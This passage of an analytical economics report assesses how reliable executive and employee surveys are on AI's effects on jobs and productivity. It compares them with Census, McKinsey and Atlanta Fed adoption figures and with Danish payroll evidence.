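| Forecast | Average outcome in a normal year | Average outcome in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| −16% | −6% | −12% |
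| 4% | 4% | −2% |
| 24% | 14% | 8% |

In the normal year, executives correctly predict which firms will do better, but they exaggerate the differences. Firms that predict fast growth grow less than they predicted, and those that predict a decline shrink less. In the bad year, a recession takes six points off every firm's growth, so the average forecast is six points too high, but the slope of actual growth on predicted growth is still 0.5.

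So a positive slope shows that forecasts help predict which firms will grow faster, but not that the average forecast is right. The best-known AI forecasts, such as the 1.4% rise in productivity, are averages, so a slope of about a half doesn't justify halving the 1.4%.

The slope may be below 1 partly because executives read too much into a recent run of good or bad months. Careless answers would also lower the slope, because a forecast entered as 40% instead of 4% is unrelated to what happens later. The UK team removes the most extreme answers, including about 4.6% of sales forecasts, often because the respondent entered the level of sales instead of the growth rate.

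The charts also make the forecasts look more precise than they are. In the version Bunn and colleagues published, each dot is the average of 1% of the 35,857 observations, which would be about 360 forecasts. Many firms could miss by ten points in either direction without moving the dots far from the line.

A separate comparison by Bunn and colleagues gives better evidence on average forecasts. They find that the UK panel's average forecasts are usually quite accurate, but were less accurate when the economy faced a large, unexpected shock, such as the pandemic or, for prices, Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That is a reason for caution about the forecasts for AI, and Yotzov and colleagues warn that AI is changing too fast to rely on extrapolating from the recent past.

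The American evidence is similar. Altig and colleagues found that executives' expectations strongly predicted their firms' growth a year later, and that executives who expressed more uncertainty made larger errors. *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* found that American factory managers' forecasts were better predictors than statistical models based on past data. But the managers were overconfident, since actual sales growth varied much more widely than the ranges they gave. The AI questions don't ask for probabilities, so they don't measure how sure an executive was.

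### Survey answers and company accounts

A weakness of the forecast test is that the "actual" growth also comes from the survey. An executive who misreported sales both times could appear to have forecast well. The UK team can check for this in the companies' annual accounts.

Yotzov and colleagues average each firm's survey answers on sales and employment over the year and compare them with the firm's accounts for the corresponding financial year, using data from 2017 to 2024. They describe the relationship as very strong for both measures. They report this check only in a footnote and an appendix chart.

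However, a close match in levels is not hard to achieve, because firms differ so much in size. The employment chart uses a logarithmic scale that runs from fewer than ten employees to several thousand, so if a firm with 200 employees reported 220, the error would hardly be visible.

Growth is a more demanding test because the same 10% error could make a stable workforce look like a rapidly expanding one. Bunn and colleagues also compared growth rates for 2017 to 2022 and again found a close match. This is probably the best evidence that the British respondents are real executives who know their firm's basic figures. A similar comparison would be especially useful for Australia, where respondents may be paid.

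Bunn and colleagues also checked some answers to one-off questions, which are more like the AI questions. During the pandemic, the share of employees that firms reported as on full-time furlough (a government scheme that paid the wages of staff who had no work) closely followed official figures. Answers about trade with the European Union also mostly matched official data, except in wholesale and retail, where firms reported a much higher share of imports in their costs than in the official data. These firms probably counted the imported goods they sold, while the official figures count only imports used in running the business.

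The retailers gave reasonable answers to a slightly different question from the one the statisticians had in mind. Even careful respondents could do the same with "the volume of sales per employee".

### How far the checks apply to AI

After presenting the national comparison and the forecast test, Yotzov and colleagues write that the results increase "our confidence in the accuracy of their forecasts of the impact of AI". The AI questions differ from the ones they tested in several ways:

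| | Questions in the three checks | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All changes in sales and employment | Only changes caused by AI |
| Period | One year back or ahead | Three years back or ahead |
| Form of answer | Numbers, with probabilities for forecasts | One of five ranges |
| Countries | US and UK (accounts for the UK only) | US, UK, Germany and Australia |
| Records to compare answers with | National statistics and company accounts | None |

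*Firm Data on AI* contains none of these checks for Germany or Australia, which supplied about half of the responses, but the authors write as if they had established the quality of all four surveys.

The difference in subject matters most, because executives can look up headcount but not the effect of AI. The effects are also tiny compared with ordinary changes in a business. British executives thought AI had reduced employment by 0.14% over three years, or about one job across seven firms with 100 employees each. A survey could match company accounts almost perfectly and still be wrong about an effect that small.

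### Can executives isolate the effect of AI?

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are best placed to judge what AI will do at their own firms and have a strong incentive to be well informed about it. The American respondents are also used to making complicated forecasts. Executives' employment forecasts partly reflect their own plans, because they help decide how many people the firm hires.

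These are good reasons to ask executives rather than outsiders, but knowing a business well is different from knowing how it would have done in other circumstances. McKenzie tested this second kind of knowledge in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* by surveying people who had entered a business plan competition in which winners received an average of $50,000. He asked winners how their business would have done if they had lost, and losers how it would have done if they had won. Because the competition was a randomised experiment, he could compare their answers with the real effect of winning.

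The losers judged fairly accurately how much winning would have raised their chances of running a firm at all, but they greatly overestimated how much it would have made the firm grow. Winners also overestimated how much the money had helped. Their task was much like that of an executive judging the past effect of AI, because both have seen what happened and must imagine the alternative.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Jakiela and her co-authors studied a programme that gave young people cash grants and business support, and found that participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how it affected the kind of work they did. This is compatible with McKenzie's results, because people may be good at judging whether something changed their main occupation or got a business started, but worse at judging how much it made a business grow. Executives answering the AI questions have to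 make the second kind of judgement, about the size of an effect.

Neither study involved finance chiefs at established companies, who have better records and more experience with numbers. But a large grant is easier to assess than AI because it arrives on a known date, while AI often enters a firm gradually, through several tools and sometimes as a new feature in software staff already use.

If executives exaggerate as McKenzie's competitors did, the expected productivity gain of 1.4% is probably too high. The finding that nine in ten saw no effect would still be fairly reliable, because people who tend to exaggerate would be unlikely to miss a large effect. But executives may also err in the opposite direction by overlooking small effects.

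Executives may confuse the effect of AI with their firm's general prospects. Growing British firms tended to expect smaller job cuts from AI, which gives a rough measure of this confusion. Even if confusion explained the whole pattern, only about a twentieth of executives' general outlook would carry over into their answers about AI. That is reassuring for most firms. But if one firm expected to grow ten percentage points faster than another, their answers would differ by about half a point, which is large next to the average British forecast of a 1.4% cut.

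In later rounds, the authors will be able to compare what an executive predicted about AI with what the same executive reports three years later. This would show whether executives' views are consistent over time, but both the prediction and the report are the executive's own judgements. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare these firms with similar ones that didn't use AI, or used it much less.

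## How the answers compare with those of US employees and other business surveys

In December 2025, about 3,000 American workers answered much the same questions about AI as the executives. Yotzov and colleagues added the questions to the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), a monthly survey of US residents aged 20 to 64. On average, the employees expected AI to create jobs at their firms over the next three years, while American executives expected it to cut them. Other business surveys and a Danish study of payroll records provide further checks on the executives' answers.

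### The employee survey

The SWAA collects between 2,500 and 10,000 responses a month. Yotzov and colleagues kept only respondents who had worked for pay in the previous week and had passed questions that test attention. Paid online surveys often include such questions, so the SWAA team probably pays respondents, but Yotzov and colleagues don't explain whether it does or how it recruits them.

Payment would matter less in a survey of employees than in a survey of executives, because employees are much more common. If 70 people in a pool of 100 are employees and 4% of the other 30 lie about having a job, the sample would include about one impostor alongside the 70 real employees.

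For the questions about jobs and productivity, Yotzov and colleagues left out contractors and the self-employed, many of whom have no employer to describe. They then weighted the answers to match the US population in 2024, using groups that combine age, sex, education and earnings. The groups don't include industry or employer size, so the weights would only partly correct a sample with too many office workers.

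A survey of workers doesn't need employment weights, because a firm with 1,000 employees is already 100 times as likely to appear in it as a firm with ten. The employees' average is therefore broadly comparable with the employment-weighted average for American executives. But the paper mentions no exclusion of government employees from the worker survey, and the executive survey mostly doesn't cover them.

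### What employees expected

| Average effect of AI | US employees | US executives | Executives in all four countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, past three years | +0.33% | −0.09% | 0.00% |
| Sales per employee, past three years | +0.49% | +0.24% | +0.29% |
| Employment, next three years | +0.45% | −1.19% | −0.68% |
| Sales per employee, next three years | +0.92% | +2.25% | +1.44% |
| Implied output, next three years | +1.37% | +1.06% | +0.76% |

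In their abstract, Yotzov and colleagues compare the employees' forecast for jobs with the four-country average for executives. A comparison with American executives is fairer, because all the employees were American. It widens the gap in job forecasts from 1.13 percentage points to 1.64 (equivalent to about 2.7 million American jobs) and the gap in productivity forecasts from 0.52 points to 1.33.

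Executives and employees both expected AI to raise their firms' output by a little over 1%, but employees thought this would take more staff and executives thought it would take fewer.

Executives probably know more than employees about future staffing because they help decide it. British executives expected most of the cuts to come from lower hiring, and employees may never hear about a vacancy their employer decided not to advertise. The SWAA sample also excluded anyone without paid work in the previous week, including people who had recently lost a job because of AI.

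Executives may have their own bias. In the Federal Reserve staff note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to present AI as a way to make their firms more efficient. He says the gap between executives and employees may be relevant, but that this needs further study.

A tendency among employees to choose the more optimistic answer could explain why the two forecasts have opposite signs, but careless answering couldn't. Random answers would average about zero, so they could shrink a forecast of −1.19% but couldn't turn it into +0.45%.

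### Differences in wording

Yotzov and colleagues describe the questions to employees and executives as identical, but the versions they print differ. Executives judged AI's effect on "the volume of sales per employee", while employees judged its effect on "sales per worker (productivity)", which some may have taken to mean how quickly they do their own work. The CFO Survey suggests that respondents give higher answers when they think of productivity more broadly. This could help explain why employees reported a larger gain so far than American executives did. It can't explain why employees expected a smaller future gain, since the wording should have raised that answer too.

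The figures for personal use differ more. In a separate survey of about 2,000 British employees, the average was about two hours a week, compared with 1.4 for British executives. American employees used AI at work for an average of 1.8 hours a week, close to the 1.7 hours for American executives. But the American employees reported the time they spent actively using generative AI in the previous week, and their average counts non-users as zero. Executives chose one of four ranges for their use of any AI in a typical week.

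### A possible error in the employee figures

Several of the employee results in the authors' summary table are the same as the Australian results in the column beside them:

| Average effect of AI | Australian executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee, past three years | +0.49% | +0.49% |
| Employment, past three years | +0.32% | +0.33% |
| Implied output, past three years | +0.82% | +0.82% |
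| Sales per employee, next three years | +0.92% | +0.92% |
| Employment, next three years | +0.05% | +0.45% |
| Implied output, next three years | +0.96% | +1.37% |

The matching output figures follow from the rows above them, which leaves two exact matches and one near match. These could be a coincidence, or someone may have copied numbers into the wrong column.

The text of the paper supports the employfees' forecasts better than their estimates for the past three years. Yotzov and colleagues put the expected effects at approximately 0.5% for jobs and around 0.9% for productivity, which agrees with the table. They describe the past effects only as "moderately positive", so the table's figures of 0.33% and 0.49% can't be confirmed from the text and are best treated as provisional. A newer version of the paper may settle the question, since the NBER's listing now names 17 authors, four more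 than the March revision.

### Why estimates of AI adoption differ so much

At the end of 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey put the share of American businesses using AI at about 18%. The consulting firm McKinsey reported 88% for the same year, as Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *The state of AI in 2025*. The 78% from the Atlanta Fed's executives falls between the two. The three surveys differ in almost every respect:

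| | Census Bureau | Atlanta Fed | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | November 2025 | June–July 2025 |
| Who answers | Someone at the business, often not an executive | Mostly senior managers | People at all levels, in 105 countries |
| What counts as use | Any business function, in the past two weeks | Any of six listed technologies, or "other", currently in use | "Regular" use in at least one business function |
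| Weighting | Results represent the share of businesses | By number of employees | By each country's share of world GDP |
| Responses | About 20,000 per two-week round | 1,032 | 1,993 |
| Payment | None | None | Not stated |

Estimates of AI adoption depend partly on what a survey counts as use. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both use AI, but until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", which could exclude the second business. The bureau then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Allen finds that the rate in manufacturing more than doubled.

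Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. According to Allen, they account for about 2% of the Census responses and 27% of the Atlanta Fed's. Allen thinks the most important reason for the gap is that the surveys differ in their samples and in what they count.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analyse the more detailed results that the Census Bureau released in May 2026. They find that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when they weight the answers by employment. The Atlanta Fed's figures are 69% without employment weights and 78% with them. The gap between 18% and 78% is 60 points, and weighting both surveys by employment narrows it by only 14 points, to 46.

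The Atlanta Fed's respondents are more senior than the Census survey's, and they see a list of technologies that may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. In the Census survey, 10–11% of respondents didn't know whether their business used AI. Even if all those businesses used it, the Census figure for the share of businesses using AI would rise only to about 29%.

Census respondents who answer "no" may also be leaving out informal use. In the same survey, 23% of firms reported that their workers used AI for work tasks, while 18% reported using AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41% and 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

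Allen reports that about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a separate survey of individuals. If only 32% of workers were at firms that said they used AI, some people must have been using it at firms that answered "no". The Census question therefore seems to measure something close to deliberate adoption by the business, while the Atlanta Fed question also captures much of the lighter use. Allen treats the 78% as a good upper bound on the share of people with access to AI tools at work.

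McKinsey's higher figure is probably due in large part to its sample. In 2025, 38% of its respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights responses by national GDP, which stops countries with many respondents from dominating the results but doesn't correct for company size. It also surveys individuals, so a large company could be counted several times. People interested in AI may also be more willing to complete a survey about it.

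Company size still can't fully explain the 88%. In the Census data, even very large firms in information, professional services and finance reported rates of only 50–60%. The wording of McKinsey's question doesn't explain the rest either, because "regular" use is a stricter test than the Atlanta Fed's.

McKinsey's account of its method doesn't mention payment, so it neither supports nor rules out Yotzov and colleagues' earlier suspicion of paid impostors. The mix of respondents is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference.

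Figures from Britain vary widely too. Yotzov and colleagues cite an official survey in which 9% of firms were using AI in 2023, a business survey in which 25% were making specific investments in AI by 2024, and an Institute of Directors survey in which 49% were using it in 2025. Some of this increase reflects real growth, but the three surveys also measured different things. Babina (2026) argues more generally, in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, that the choice of data can change the conclusions of research on AI.

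### The latest adoption figures

The Census figure has risen since the executives answered the survey. It rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026) averages the six latest rounds in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and finds rates of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% among those with one to four.

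Later Census figures may be harder to compare. From 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding a note that this was the new name for AI. It also changed the examples, so a sudden rise or fall after that date could come from the wording.

McKinsey's figure hardly moved, reaching 89% in a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). That figure has little room to grow, so the share of AI-using organisations expanding AI across the business is more informative. It rose from 38% to 44%.

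The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure is based on records from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical of American businesses. These records also don't capture AI use at firms whose staff use only free tools.

### A larger survey on jobs

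The Census Bureau also asked how AI had affected each business's total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of those who answered reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. Tabarrok finds that answers were similar across firm sizes and that weighting them by employment made little difference.

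These percentages seem to cover only firms that used AI. Tabarrok treats them that way, and the earlier results support him. About 5% of all firms used AI at the time, but 5.4% of respondents reported a change in employment, which would hardly be possible if the respondents included firms that didn't use AI.

About 117,000 businesses answered these AI questions. If 18% of them used AI, around 20,000 answered the employment question, roughly 20 times the Atlanta Fed's sample. They answered at about the same time as the executives, but the Census Bureau found them in a different way, so the executives' answer is much less likely to be due to something peculiar to the central banks' panels.

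| Effect of AI on employment | Atlanta Fed | Census Bureau | McKinsey, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Past three years | Past six months | Past year |
| Who answered | All firms | Apparently firms using AI | People at organisations using AI |
| Little or no change | 89% | 95.7% | About two-thirds |

The Atlanta Fed and Census results differ more than they appear to. If none of the American firms that don't use AI reported an effect in the Atlanta Fed survey, then about 14% of the firms that use it did, compared with 4.3% in the Census survey. Much of the difference is probably due to the Atlanta Fed survey's longer period, since three years gives firms more time to notice a change than six months.

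The Census result is also limited, because only about 10% of invited businesses took part and those that did had to make the same difficult judgement as the executives.

AI use was also still limited at most of these firms, which may be why so few had seen a change. Tabarrok reports that 64% of AI users had changed nothing about the business to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. This is a correlation, but it suggests the share reporting no change could fall as firms use AI more heavily.

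McKinsey's respondents reported more change than either group, with 14% saying that AI had contributed to a decline in their organisation's workforce over the past year. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% had expected a decline. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether people in business can predict AI's effect on jobs, and it suggests that they expect cuts too soon. The cuts that executives predicted in the four-country survey could be too large for the same reason.

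Predictions about adoption have been more accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% of American businesses expected to use AI within six months, and about 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government paper described by TechInformed. Firms largely control whether they use a tool, but its effect on staffing also depends on how well it works.

### What Danish payroll records show

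In September 2026, economists at Denmark's central bank published *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), which estimates AI's effects from wage records rather than people's opinions. They matched firms' answers about AI use in an official technology survey to monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They then compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use.

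Because the two groups differed from the start, the researchers estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm later departed from it. Compared with similar firms without AI, adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and about 11% below by late 2025.

The whole employment shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which ended up about 15% below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller firms hired fewer people instead of laying off more, and wages didn't change. Across all adopters, employment fell about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below in the rest.

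Bonin and colleagues found little effect on total employment in Denmark, because the AI adopters that shrank employ too few people to change the total much. Industries more exposed to AI lost jobs, but the researchers link only about a quarter of that pattern to firms adopting AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) wrote that effects on the US labour market also appeared "small and somewhat mixed".

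### How both findings can hold

An executive could easily overlook a shortfall like the one in Denmark. A hypothetical firm with 40 employees at the end of 2022, growing by 5% a year, would have had about 46 by the end of 2025. If it were 15% below that trend, it would have had about 39. Its executive would see little change in headcount and no layoffs, and might reasonably answer "no impact".

Bonin and colleagues needed monthly payroll records for many firms to see the pattern. When they repeated their analysis with yearly balance-sheet data, the results were compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 5% rise.

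The weights in the four-country study also give little influence to small firms that had adopted AI. American firms with fewer than 100 employees employ about a third of workers. If 15% of these firms had adopted AI by 2023, the same share as among all Danish firms, their executives' answers would carry about 5% of the weight in the US results, too little to change those results much even if all of them had reported job losses.

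That reconciles the shares better than it reconciles the averages. A 15% shortfall at firms with 5% of the jobs would reduce total employment by about 0.75%, far more than the 0.09% that American executives reported. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because small firms were less likely than large ones to adopt AI early. But if AI did cause a shortfall close to this size in the US, many executives must have missed it.

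The other possibility is that AI didn't cause the Danish shortfall. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that it did, and they think a firm's decisions about AI and staffing are often part of the same strategy. An owner who had already decided to stop expanding might buy AI tools to help the existing staff cope. Payroll records would then show employment falling below the firm's trend after it adopted AI, but the owner would be right to say that AI had no impact on employment. The trend is also based on only two years, when many firms were still recovering from the pandemic, so some adopters may have been growing unusually fast before they slowed down.

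In Britain, executives at larger firms expected AI to cut a larger share of jobs, but in the Danish results, only the smaller adopters fell behind in employment. Large firms may take longer to change their staffing, so their cuts could still come.
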